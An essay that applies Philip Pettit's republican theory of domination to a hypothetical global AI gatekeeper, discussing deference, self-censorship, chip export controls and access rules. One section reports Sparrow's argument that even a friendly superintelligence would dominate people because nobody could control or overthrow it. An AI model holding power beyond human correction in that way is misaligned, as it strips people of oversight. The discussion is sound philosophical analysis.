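# Servility, self-censorship and the eyeball test under a global AI gatekeeper

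## What an AI gatekeeper is and who would depend on it

An AI gatekeeper is an actor whose permission others need to build, train, study or use advanced artificial intelligence. It might be a government, a company, an alliance of states or an international agency. In the extreme case, it has stopped all rival development of the most advanced systems and licenses smaller models, products that run on its own models, and research into how those models behave. Political theorists in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, hold that people at the mercy of such an actor are unfree even while it treats them well. Applied to AI, this idea leads to a prediction about how people will behave and a moral complaint about their position, which need different kinds of support.

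*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most direct route to a gatekeeper, in which the first actor to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every task, gains such a large advantage that it can forcibly stop every other AI programme and make its own lead permanent. The paper also discusses a gentler route, in which a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States gets ahead and then uses diplomatic pressure to bring other countries into a non-proliferation regime. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order in which one agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A gatekeeper could have much less power than a singleton, leaving taxes, borders and criminal law to others while still deciding who trains a large model. Very few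 people might hold this power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, names a single company, a project leader or one part of the national security establishment as the possible controllers of an American system.

Others would depend on the gatekeeper because it would control their access to AI through some mix of four means. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, so whoever controls their sale and use can prevent the training. Those who don't train their own models use someone else's over a network, and the supplier can cut them off. A law or treaty can make it an offence to train or run certain systems without a licence. The threat of force, such as sabotage of or an attack on a data centre, may back up these controls by deterring anyone from going ahead without permission.

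### A well-meaning gatekeeper and three dependents

Suppose such a gatekeeper exists and means well. It took control because it believed an open race would end in disaster. It grants most applications and has never refused a licence because the applicant had criticised it, but nothing prevents it from doing so. No court hears appeals against its decisions, no rule requires it to give reasons, and rejected applicants have no other supplier.

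A middle-sized state wants its own public model, trained in its own languages, for schools, clinics and government offices. It has the money and the engineers, but it also needs chips and a training permit that it must renew every two years.

A firm sells software that reads medical records and drafts letters for doctors. The software runs on a model that the gatekeeper licenses, and without the model the firm has nothing to sell.

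A researcher has found a flaw in the gatekeeper's safety report. The report's main reassurance rests on a test that would miss the failure it was supposed to detect. Her evidence comes from experiments she runs on the gatekeeper's models under a research licence.

### The terms, applied to the example

In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defines *interference* more broadly than force but more narrowly than influence. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, by replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), by misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do one of these things. In the example, the gatekeeper has not interfered in any of these ways with the researcher's choice whether to publish. It would remove the option by blocking publication outright, and replace it by making loss of the licence the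 penalty for publishing. It would misrepresent the option by telling her falsely that a corrected report was about to appear, and threaten her by letting her know that renewal depended on her tact.

*Unchecked power* is the ability to interfere more or less at will. The gatekeeper has it over the state because it could refuse the next training permit for any reason or none. Republicans traditionally call such power "arbitrary", and Pettit warns that the word means only that nothing controls the power, however wisely the holder uses it. A refusal that saved the world from a reckless project could still be an exercise of arbitrary power.

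Republicans disagree about what would count as a check. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, report that some want the affected person to hold the control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by that person's allies or by well-designed legal constraints. On the first view, the state would need some say over the gatekeeper's decisions; on the second, an independent court might be enough. Republicans widely agree, though, that protection must hold whatever the powerful party wants. On this account, the gatekeeper's good character would not count as a check, although it would be valuable because it makes interference unlikely.

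*Domination* means being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not the other ever uses it. The firm has renewed its licence on time every year and has never received a complaint, but it is still dominated because it stays in business only while the gatekeeper is willing. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time.

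The dominating party must know that it has the power, but the dominated party need not. If the firm bought its model through a reseller and learned only years later who could have switched it off, it was dominated throughout. Pettit distinguishes the domination of a single choice, which may always be bad to some degree, from the domination of a person, which is clearly objectionable and concerns the basic liberties. These are the choices that everyone in a society can and should enjoy at once under the protection of law. Publishing a criticism is fairly clearly one of them, but it is much more doubtful that training a national model or selling medical software is. Pettit is also willing to assume that the domination of a collective body matters only through its effect on the individuals within it, so a complaint on behalf of the state or the firm has to be based on the effect on citizens,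 employees or owners.

The remaining terms describe what dependents do. *Deference* is adjusting what one says or does to the wishes of a more powerful party because of its power. The state defers if its delegates back the gatekeeper's proposal at a standards meeting, against the advice of their own experts, with the permit renewal in mind. By this definition, a firm that adopts the gatekeeper's security advice because the advice is sound does not defer, although its behaviour would look the same to an outside observer. Deference is therefore hard to measure, since agreement and fear can produce the same vote or the same silence.

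*Servility* is deference that has become habitual, including flattery and the surrender of one's own judgement, and it can continue after people stop feeling afraid. Ten years on, for example, the state's technology ministry might no longer commission its own analyses of the gatekeeper's proposals. It might open every public statement by thanking the gatekeeper, and its officials might settle disagreements among themselves by guessing what the gatekeeper would prefer.

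*Self-censorship* is withholding a view, a finding or a project for fear of how a more powerful party may respond. The researcher censors herself if she leaves the flaw out of her paper to protect her licence, but not if she leaves it out because she doubts her own experiments. A *chilling effect* occurs when fear of a sanction discourages people from doing something they are allowed to do. It usually shows across a population rather than in any one person. In the example, every licence holder may lawfully examine the gatekeeper's safety reports. If research groups still drift towards safer subjects because they fear for their licences, that is a chilling effect, even if no group could say exactly what it gave up.

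### The causal claim and the status claim

Republicans who object to the gatekeeper could be making either of two claims.

The *causal claim* is that unchecked power produces deference even when the powerful party does not interfere. It would be false if the state, the firm and the researcher spoke and acted just as they would if they did not need the gatekeeper's permission. A proper test would compare dependents with otherwise similar people who are not dependent, or follow the same people as their dependence begins or ends, in settings where the powerful party has neither punished nor threatened anyone.

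That last condition is hard to meet because a credible threat already counts as interference on Pettit's definition. Suppose an official of the gatekeeper tells the researcher that renewals are "always a matter of trust". If that was a veiled warning, her later silence is a response to interference, and someone who thinks that only interference matters can explain it. If it was small talk, her silence supports the causal claim. The same problem arises when the gatekeeper has punished one critic and a hundred others go quiet. The hundred have suffered no interference themselves, but they have learned something about how likely it is. The clearest evidence comes from cases with no recorded punishment and no hints, which are rare.

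The *status claim* is that dependence wrongs people even if they never defer. On this view, the researcher has a complaint against needing another's permission to publish, even if she publishes everything and the licence arrives on time. No survey or experiment can establish this, because it is not a claim about how anyone will behave. Only moral argument can support it, by drawing on judgements about comparable cases and testing whether a simpler account, such as the risk of future interference, explains those judgements just as well.

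Pettit's account separates the causal claim that domination produces fear and deference from the status claim that dependence is wrong in itself. He expects domination to be common knowledge in most cases and, where it is, to prompt the fear or deference for which it gives good reason, but he calls this connection contingent. A brave person with every reason to defer may refuse, and a timid one may cringe before somebody who has no power over her. People also defer for reasons unrelated to anyone's power to interfere, such as to win affection or patronage. So a researcher who publishes in defiance is evidence against the causal claim, at least in her own case, but not against the status claim. Equally, proof that dependents everywhere censor themselves would not show that dependence is wrong in itself.

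The two claims also imply different remedies. If only the causal claim is true, the harm is in the consequences: the flaw in the safety report goes uncorrected, the state accepts rules that suit it badly, and the gatekeeper makes worse decisions because nobody tells it about its mistakes. Protected channels for criticism might then repair much of the damage without changing the gatekeeper's power. If the status claim is true, such channels would not be enough unless they also limited what the gatekeeper could do.

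### Partial gatekeepers

No global AI gatekeeper exists. Pettit counts being under the power of an existing agent as domination, but not the mere possibility that such an agent might appear. On that view, nobody today is dominated by a global gatekeeper, though people have reason to worry about one in proportion to its likelihood. Partial gatekeepers do exist, each with control over some technologies, places or people. Two of them are the United States and China, which Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes as tightening their control over the most capable models.

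Evidence from partial gatekeepers can mislead in either direction. Those who depend on one can often turn to a rival supplier, a court or another country, so they may defer less than they would under a global gatekeeper. But many real powers have at some point refused or punished somebody, so silence may be a reaction to that interference, which would make the claim that dependence alone causes silence look stronger than it is.

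Chips are the most developed example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, put a new rule into effect on 19 November 2026. According to *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a summary by the law firm Dechert, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of computing capacity) to companies headquartered in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. The rule also extends licence requirements to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The department may add more countries.

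The control still applies after the chips arrive. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes, and BIS can also create a licence requirement by informing a party that particular items pose an unacceptable risk. A company cannot avoid the control by moving its operations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

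A gatekeeper can become less strict while gaining discretion, as the American rules for China show. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the office would deny licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. Applicants gained a better chance of a licence, but they probably also came to depend more on how officials judged each application, which is the kind of dependence that concerns republicans. BIS still differs from the gatekeeper in the example because it works under published rules with stated thresholds and is taking public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, although a ministry in Jakarta or Brasília may consider that a weak check.

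Licensing can also come with firmer limits on the regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Australian government's plan, announced on 10 November 2026, to make companies with the most advanced models meet safety and security duties if they wish to operate in Australia. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. The regulator could interfere with companies, but its power would come from legislation and apply in one country. Nobody can yet judge how well the law will confine it, because the government has not published a draft or settled which companies the duties will cover.

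Access to the models themselves is the lever that changed most in 2026. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain, which for a time lost its access to new models for safety testing, is probably the nearest real counterpart to the middle-sized state. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Britain's AI minister would argue for developing more technology at home to gain a greater say over how AI shapes the future. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* records that the government awarded the first contracts from a £180 million "sovereign AI" programme in December 2026. One winner will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its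 systems, and the other will work to make the state's computing cheaper and more efficient. Neither contract is for a national model like the one the state in the example wants to train.

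## Why republicans expect deference without interference

The belief that dependence breeds deference is much older than AI, and republicans trace it to the Roman law of slavery. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, told its history in a 2002 essay in the London Review of Books. Roman law divided everyone into free persons and slaves, and it defined slavery as subjection to another's dominion, so a slave with a kind master was still a slave. Mantzavinos (2021), in *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, imagines a lunch conversation between a student and Philip Pettit, drawing freely on Pettit's books for his lines. The imagined Pettit describes the free Roman as someone who lived under his own jurisdiction and did not have to make his choices *cum permissu*, "with permission". The state, the firm and the researcher in the example all need such permission.

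Critics of Charles I revived the Roman idea in seventeenth-century England. The Crown claimed that it could override civil rights in times of necessity, much as the gatekeeper took control to prevent a disaster. The critics replied that people would then hold their property and liberty as licences from the king rather than as rights. According to Skinner, they objected not only that such liberties were insecure but also that people who know they are free only because somebody has chosen not to stop them are already less free. They thought this knowledge inclines people to make some choices and avoid others, even if the ruler has never threatened anyone.

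On this argument, awareness of dependence limits freedom by changing how people choose, which ties the status claim to the causal claim. The firm that bought its model through a reseller is therefore a hard case. Pettit counts it as dominated throughout, but it could not have adjusted its behaviour to please a gatekeeper it had never heard of.

In his London Review of Books essay, Skinner takes his account of servility from Tacitus, the historian of the early Roman emperors. Subjects of an unaccountable ruler avoid saying or doing anything that he might take as a challenge or a reproach. They also lose the freedom to stay quiet, because anyone he asks for advice has to endorse what he already wants to do. Over time their unused talents and virtues waste away. Tacitus concludes that servitude inevitably breeds servility, which Skinner reports as a law of psychology. The English parliamentarians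 shared this worry and added that a ruler surrounded by flatterers has little hope of hearing frank advice.

Tacitus is weak evidence for the causal claim, though. His *Annals* describe how the historian Cremutius Cordus starved himself to death after being prosecuted for praising Caesar's assassins. Senators who kept quiet after that were responding to interference they had seen, so their silence cannot show the effect of dependence alone.

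Mary Wollstonecraft applied the idea to marriage, where a husband might never punish his wife. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), she argued that women who depended on men for everything learned to please and manipulate them, and that men then mistook these habits for female nature. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) places her among several early feminists who extended the criticism of arbitrary political power to patriarchal power. If Wollstonecraft was right, an observer who sees the habit but not how it formed may mistake it for character or sincere agreement.

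Pettit's favourite case is also a marriage, that of Nora and Torvald in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Nineteenth-century law gives Torvald, a successful young banker, great power over his wife, but he dotes on her and denies her almost nothing. He does forbid macaroons, which she hides in her skirts. In the dialogue by Mantzavinos, Pettit says that Nora escapes interference only by her husband's grace and favour, and that this good fortune does not make her a free woman. When she needs a favour from Torvald, she plays his "little squirrel", one of his pet names for her.

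### Interference, invigilation and inhibition

Pettit extended this thinking to relations between states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), where he distinguished three ways a stronger party can control a weaker one.

The most obvious problem is *interference*. For example, the gatekeeper might refuse the middle-sized state a training permit until the state drops one of its own safety standards.

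In *invigilation*, the stronger party stands by, ready to act if it dislikes what it sees. Suppose the state submits a plan for its national model and the gatekeeper approves of it. The state gets what it wanted, but the gatekeeper would have withheld the permit if it had disliked the plan. The outcome depended on the gatekeeper's wishes even though the gatekeeper did not interfere, just as an exam supervisor controls a room in which nobody tries to cheat.

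In *inhibition*, the weaker party restrains itself because it knows or believes that the stronger one could step in. It may censor itself, as when the state's ministry never drafts a plan it thinks the gatekeeper would dislike. It may also try to placate the stronger party, perhaps by supporting one of the gatekeeper's proposals shortly before the permit comes up for renewal.

Pettit calls inhibition the most powerful form of control. To interfere, the gatekeeper must find out what the state is doing, decide against it, enforce the decision and put up with the resentment. To invigilate, it must at least keep watch. Inhibition requires neither effort nor attention from the gatekeeper, because the weaker party restrains itself. It also affects plans the gatekeeper never hears about, including some it would have welcomed. A nervous ministry has to guess where the limits are and will probably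 leave a margin for error, so it may give up more than the gatekeeper would ever have demanded. Because the gatekeeper hasn't refused anything, the ministry also has no decision to appeal against.

However, inhibition depends on what the weaker party believes, and that belief can be false. A gatekeeper that lost the ability to switch off foreign data centres without their owners knowing could go on inhibiting those owners for years. Self-censorship in a ministry is therefore evidence of fear, but it doesn't establish whether the gatekeeper's power is real.

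Pettit uses this analysis to reject an arrangement similar to a well-meaning AI gatekeeper, in which one benevolent state polices the world. That state might stop wars and never exploit its position, but other states would still have reason to keep it "sweet". Their safety would depend on its continued goodwill, so they would watch for signs of displeasure and avoid giving offence. Its kindness would not solve this problem and might even worsen it, because states that benefit from its favour have more to lose.

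The AI gatekeeper has less power than the police officer in one respect, since it controls one technology and need not have an army. But its dependents need its cooperation more often. A peaceful state might go for decades without asking the police officer for anything, whereas the state in the example must renew its permit every two years. If Pettit is right about inhibition, these regular renewals should strengthen the inhibition. None of this proves that a state would be better off without a police officer. A weak country with an aggressive neighbour might reasonably choose a distant protector that it has to flatter, because the alternative is a worse form of dependence. Pettit's objection to the protector's power would still apply.

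### How a small fear can silence a critic

A simple calculation shows how inhibition can work on a sensible person. The researcher has found a flaw in the gatekeeper's safety report and must decide whether to publish. Suppose that publishing is worth 1 to her, in whatever units she uses to compare outcomes, and that losing her access to the gatekeeper's models would cost her 100, because her career depends on them. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the gatekeeper will respond by cancelling her licence. Her expected loss from publishing is the chance multiplied by the cost:

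0.02 × 100 = 2

Since 2 is greater than 1, she stays silent. With these invented values, she will stay silent whenever she puts the chance of losing access above 1 per cent. The gatekeeper has done nothing and may not know that she exists. If every other researcher reasons the same way, nobody publishes a criticism or loses a licence. The gatekeeper can then truthfully say that it has never punished a critic.

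Because the researchers stay silent, they also can't learn whether they were right to be afraid. The true chance of reprisal might be 2 per cent or zero, but they could find out only by publishing. Meanwhile, the uncorrected flaw harms everyone who relies on the safety report. The researcher's calculation doesn't include that harm, since the value of 1 covers only what publication is worth to her.

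Flattery can be sensible too. Suppose she could add a preface praising the gatekeeper's commitment to safety. She would lose 0.3 in self-respect, but the feared chance of losing her licence would fall to 0.5 per cent. Her total expected loss would then be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she would publish with the preface. An observer would see a critic who speaks freely and seems to be on good terms with the gatekeeper.

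The result changes if she has somewhere else to go, legal protection, or nothing to fear. Suppose her 2 per cent comes entirely from the worry that the gatekeeper might turn hostile, in which case it would certainly cancel her licence.

| Situation | Feared chance of losing access | Cost of losing access | Expected loss | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier and no court | 2% | 100 | 2 | Stay silent |
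| A rival supplier offers a usable substitute | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | Publish |
| A court would block nine in ten hostile cancellations | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 | Publish |
| She is certain the gatekeeper will stay friendly | 0% | 100 | 0 | Publish |

People may defer less to today's partial gatekeepers than they would to a global one because they can turn to a rival supplier, even though having that option doesn't make the gatekeepers any kinder.

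When the chance is zero, the researcher has no motive to stay silent. Habits formed by earlier fear might keep her quiet for a while, but a newcomer who had never been afraid would not share them. The calculation therefore explains how people can defer without actual interference, but not without *expected* interference. Defenders of negative liberty will say that their own theory already accounts for expected interference.

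A republican who still objects when the chance is zero has only the status claim left, and needs a moral argument for it.

### The doorkeeper and the flatterer

Pettit's best-known argument of this kind begins with an image from Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth century's most influential defender of negative liberty. Berlin compared a person's options to doors and held that freedom depends on how many are open and how far. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit 2009) contrasts this with the view of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that only the door a person pushes on matters. For Hobbes, someone who shuts a tennis court does not obstruct a man who has no wish to play.

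Berlin rejected Hobbes's view because it would let a prisoner become free just by ceasing to want to leave. He thought this absurd and concluded that a choice is free only if every option is open, including the ones nobody tries to take. Hobbes would count the researcher as free once she lost interest in publishing, but for Berlin it would still matter whether she could have published.

Pettit argues that Berlin should have gone further. He imagines a doorkeeper who can lock a door, jam it or hide it, which correspond to removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and misrepresenting it. The argument, which he developed at length in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), goes like this:

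1. Suppose that people are free in a choice whenever all its doors are open, even if a doorkeeper could close any of them at will.
2. A doorkeeper who feels goodwill towards someone will leave the doors open for that person.
3. People can sometimes win a doorkeeper's goodwill by flattery.
4. It follows that people can sometimes make themselves free by flattery.
5. But it is absurd to think that people can make themselves free by flattery.
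6. Therefore open doors are not enough for freedom while the doorkeeper has this power.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that flattery cannot make anyone free. The claims about goodwill and flattery are ordinary facts about people, and the opening supposition is made only to be refuted. Pettit supports the main premise by comparing the flatterer with Berlin's prisoner. Both seem to gain their freedom by changing themselves to suit somebody else's power, and Pettit thinks that if this is absurd for the prisoner, it is just as absurd for the flatterer.

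The two cases differ because the door stays locked when the prisoner stops wanting to leave, but opens when the flatterer succeeds. Someone could therefore agree with Berlin about the prisoner and still think that the flatterer gains some freedom, though in a humiliating way. Pettit needs the further claim that she has gained only permission, which the doorkeeper can withdraw. Many people will find that claim convincing, but it is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

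The argument also fits the example imperfectly, because the gatekeeper is friendly by disposition and nobody had to flatter it. Pettit covers such cases with a second argument, based on another of Berlin's ideas, that each person should be master of some area of life. If the doors in that area stay open only because the doorkeeper is kind, the person is still subject to the doorkeeper's will. The doorkeeper may have no particular wish about what the person does, but if the kindness failed, a different wish would take effect. Pettit adds that this can be true of doorkeepers who do not want subjects, so the researcher would still depend on the gatekeeper even if it sincerely regretted her dependence.

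Pettit uses probabilities to make his difference from Berlin precise. A person can publish or withhold, and the doorkeeper can be friendly or hostile, which gives four cases. For Berlin, it is enough that the chance of interference is low for each option as things stand, even if only because the doorkeeper is friendly. Pettit requires it to be low in all four cases, including when the doorkeeper is hostile.

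In the table, a researcher who is certain that the gatekeeper will stay friendly has zero chance of losing her licence for publishing, so Berlin has no complaint. But if the gatekeeper did become hostile, the chance would be 100 per cent, so the arrangement fails Pettit's condition. With the court, the chance under a hostile gatekeeper falls to 10 per cent. The court leaves her with slightly more to fear than perfect friendliness would, but it makes her much freer in Pettit's sense. A republican and a defender of negative liberty could therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about which researcher is better off.

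Non-domination is one of the benefits that Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, calls "modally demanding". A benefit like pleasure only has to be present, but a person has freedom as non-domination only if she would still escape interference if others became indifferent to her. The difference is like that between being dry because the sun is shining and being dry because one has a roof. Most people want a roof because they expect rain. According to the status claim, they should value it even where they are certain it will never rain, which is much harder to accept.

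### Friendly superintelligence and digital domination

In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to superintelligence, arguing against the hope that such a system would be safe if its makers could make it friendly. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replied that the pets of kind owners are still pets. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), a critical reply, restates Sparrow's reasoning as follows. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. Even a friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere in their choices in ways they could not control, so they should not want one to exist.

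Sparrow considers and rejects several ways in which friendliness might remove the domination. A machine that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. A machine that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be closer to a decent government. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might try to make the machine incapable of unfriendly wishes, but he is unsure whether they could, or whether the result would still count as an agent. He also predicts that people would pander to the machine in case it turned against them, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them.

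Luck tests this argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in human choices, and people could not control God or remove God from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject this conclusion, which would require them to give up one of Sparrow's premises. He also points out that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a true republic. According to *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University news item about his work, Luck concludes that if domination by a friendly superintelligence is bad, the reason is not loss of freedom, provided that the machine tries to give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere for the right reasons.

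Luck's defence does little to justify a human gatekeeper because it relies on an agent whose goodness is beyond doubt, and no government, company or agency meets that standard. The people who run the gatekeeper will retire or lose office, and their successors may think differently. Sparrow's conclusion does not fully apply to a human gatekeeper either. He thinks people should not build a superintelligence because they could never control it, but they could control a human institution with courts, elections or rival suppliers. His argument therefore supports demanding checks on the gatekeeper's power, and it supports abolition only if no check would work.

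Hamilton looks for domination in the algorithms that already choose which advertisements and social media posts people see. His main example of deference without interference is a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has obstructed him, but he has changed his behavior to avoid the algorithm's response. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to escape punishment.

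The comparison is strained because the shopper expects the advertisements to appear, so his prediction of their effects explains his behaviour without any appeal to unchecked power. Even if the advertisements did interfere with his plans, Hamilton would have trouble calling this unjust. He accepts Pettit's condition that interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and nobody intends to ruin the proposal. His other examples include teenagers who adjust their behaviour to improve their place in Snapchat's ranking of friends, and academics who shape their research to suit highly rated journals. These people are probably seeking approval more than avoiding harm, but they show how readily people adapt to a system that can affect their standing, even when nobody designed it to control them.

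Hamilton's argument is stronger where it concerns power itself. He grants that recent research has eased some fears about the effects of social media algorithms, but maintains that the companies' ability to influence users compromises their liberty whether or not the companies use it. This is the status claim, and studies that find little influence do not refute it. He also answers the objection that users can leave. Google, for instance, collects data through email and document storage that many people need for work, so leaving can be extremely difficult. The researcher has the same problem when she has no other supplier.

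The case in Hamilton's paper closest to AI gatekeeping is that of Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI cut off his access to end the bid. Hamilton accepts that barring an AI candidate may seem reasonable, but he objects that a company removed a potential candidate from an election when the people affected had little power over its decision. The case shows that a supplier can decide a political question by withdrawing a model, but because OpenAI interfered, it cannot show that people defer when a supplier does nothing.

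To reduce this kind of power, Hamilton wants companies to explain their algorithms' recommendations and make them easier to override. He also wants new supranational institutions, because national governments struggle to hold multinational companies to account. But an international institution strong enough to control every AI company would itself be a gatekeeper, and the companies, states and researchers under it would need some way to contest its decisions.

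## The eyeball test and what it asks of people, firms and states

Any institution strong enough to protect people from one another has some power over them, so republicans need a standard for how much protection is enough. Pettit's standard is the *eyeball test*. In the version Pettit gave in September 2026, people have enough security when they can look others in the eye and the others' power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference.

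Pettit set out the ideal of non-domination before the eyeball test, in *Republicanism* (1997). In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he recalls that later exchanges with allies and critics led him to introduce or clarify the tests for applying it. *On the People's Terms* (2012) gave the eyeball test a central place. In *Republican Justice* (2015), the philosopher Nicholas Southwood quotes the 2012 book's description of free people as having no need "to bow or scrape, toady or kowtow, fawn or flatter".

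Pettit rejects measuring freedom by adding up how much undominated choice each person has. He thinks the sum would be very hard to do, because power over a choice varies in whether it is lasting or a lucky opportunity, how heavy the penalty is, and how many obstacles the powerful party faces. A total would also miss the equal standing that republicans traditionally cared about. Two neighbours are equally free persons if neither has reason to fear the other, even if one owns a private plane and the other takes the bus.

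### Reasons, not feelings

The eyeball test depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid. Timid people may defer without good reason, and brave people may refuse to defer even when they have one, so self-censorship doesn't settle whether people pass the test. Finding out whether researchers pass would require reading their licences, learning who hears appeals and checking whether the gatekeeper obeys the rulings. Widespread silence might still be a good reason to investigate.

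Pettit's versions of the test seem to differ on whether people must know they are safe. Southwood reads the 2012 book as requiring safeguards that everyone knows about, so that each person has a publicly acknowledged status. In the 2026 paper, Pettit says that people will have no motivating reason for fear or deference if they become aware of their security, but that they may never become aware of it. If a treaty gave researchers a right of appeal and nobody told them, they would probably pass the later version of the test and fail the earlier one. The earlier version is closer to what most people would mean by looking someone in the eye.

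The reason for fear must also come from someone's power to interfere. A gatekeeper that gave prizes to its admirers would give researchers a reason to flatter it, but this alone would not make them fail the test, because Pettit treats a reward that people can refuse as an extra option. Licences are harder to classify. A supplier with many competitors is arguably just ending an offer when it declines to renew a contract, but a gatekeeper that has shut down every competitor removes the option altogether when it does the same. The distinction isn't sharp, because Pettit also counts an international agency as interfering if it threatens to withhold important assistance.

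The phrase "good reason" is hard to apply when interference is very unlikely. A researcher who is certain that the gatekeeper will stay friendly can still object to its power, but it is doubtful that this power gives her a good reason for *fear*. We can conclude that she fails the eyeball test only if we already accept the status claim. The test is therefore a way of applying that claim and cannot serve as an independent argument for it.

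### Which choices the test protects

The test covers only the basic liberties. Pettit's usual list includes freedom of thought, religion, speech, association and movement, the freedom to own and trade under accepted property rules, and the freedom to change jobs. A choice qualifies only if everyone can exercise it at once and it keeps its appeal when they do. People cannot all drive on whichever side of the road they like, and the liberty to address a meeting at any moment would be worthless if everyone used it together. Laws and norms, such as traffic rules and rules of debate, can often create a version of such a liberty that everyone can use. The list must also include every choice that qualifies, because leaving one out would put some people at others' mercy.

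The list needs to include only general liberties, since more specific ones follow from them. A person who is free to communicate what she thinks is also free to publish that a safety test is flawed, provided this is compatible with everyone else's basic liberties. The researcher therefore needs no special right to criticise AI companies or regulators.

The freedom to train a large model is harder to derive from anything on the list. People can think and trade without training one, so it does not clearly follow from freedom of thought or the freedom to trade, and there may never be enough chips for everyone to train one at once. Southwood mentions extravagant purchases as a choice that the test plainly leaves unprotected, and a training run that only a few could ever afford seems similar.

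However, Pettit expects the list to change with culture and technology, so citizens today can claim liberties no Roman would have thought of. If people someday could not work, study or see a doctor without advanced AI, they would have a strong claim to *use* it securely. Their claim to *build* it would still be weaker, unless they could not use it securely without being able to build it.

Local standards determine how much protection is enough for the choices on the list. In 2016 Pettit wrote of "the strictest local standards". He does not demand complete protection, and in 2026 he allowed that some penalties are too trivial to matter and that social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful without the law. Having to fill in an annual form would not make the researcher fail the eyeball test. Social pressure might make a gatekeeper hesitate to punish a scientist if it needed scientists'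 good opinion, but a firmer restraint would be necessary if it needed nobody's.

### Bad luck and ill will

The eyeball test concerns people's dealings with one another, including the companies and associations they form. A kindly colonial government could protect its subjects from one another so well that they all passed the eyeball test, and still be able to treat them however it liked. Pettit therefore uses the *tough-luck test* for public power. A government always disappoints somebody, for instance by building a prison near their home. Its citizens pass the test if those who lose out have good reason to think that the decision was just bad luck and not necessarily a sign of hostility or indifference towards them. As with the eyeball test, the result depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, so citizens can pass even if the losers are convinced that officials are persecuting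 them. They can pass even if an official did act out of spite, provided that the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision anyway.

Pettit argues that people have this reassurance only if they share equally in controlling the government. He describes several means of control, including rules that limit officials (such as the separation of powers and entrenched rights), freedom to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and elections or supervised appointments.

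In his 2026 paper, Pettit identifies three powers by which a state could dominate its citizens: keeping them within its borders by force, treating like cases differently, and imposing whatever uniform rules it chose. He does not blame any state for the fact that everyone must live under one, because no agent arranged the world that way. The gatekeeper has no such excuse, since it became inescapable by deliberately stopping its rivals. Published criteria and an independent court would keep it from singling out the researcher, but not from forbidding every licence holder to publish on safety testing. To limit the power to impose such rules, those who live under them would need a share in making them, but most of the gatekeeper's dependents are foreigners with no vote in its government.

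A gatekeeper can dominate people even when the danger it guards against is real. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards who work for a local council. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the people on the beach. But if they followed published rules about tides and fitness, and the council answered to the swimmers and heard complaints, a man they turned away could put it down to bad luck. An AI regulator could meet the tough-luck test in much the same way while still refusing dangerous projects.

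### Straight talk between peoples

For relations between peoples, Pettit proposes the *straight-talk test*. A people passes if its representatives can speak plainly with those of other peoples, and with bodies such as multinational companies, without having to beg or put up with anyone entitled to talk like a master. The test allows hard bargaining. Pettit admits that it is "not quite so vivid or persuasive" as the eyeball test, and one reason may be that diplomats seldom speak plainly to anyone. A minister who praises a foreign leader may be afraid of him, but she may also be following protocol or seeking a trade deal.

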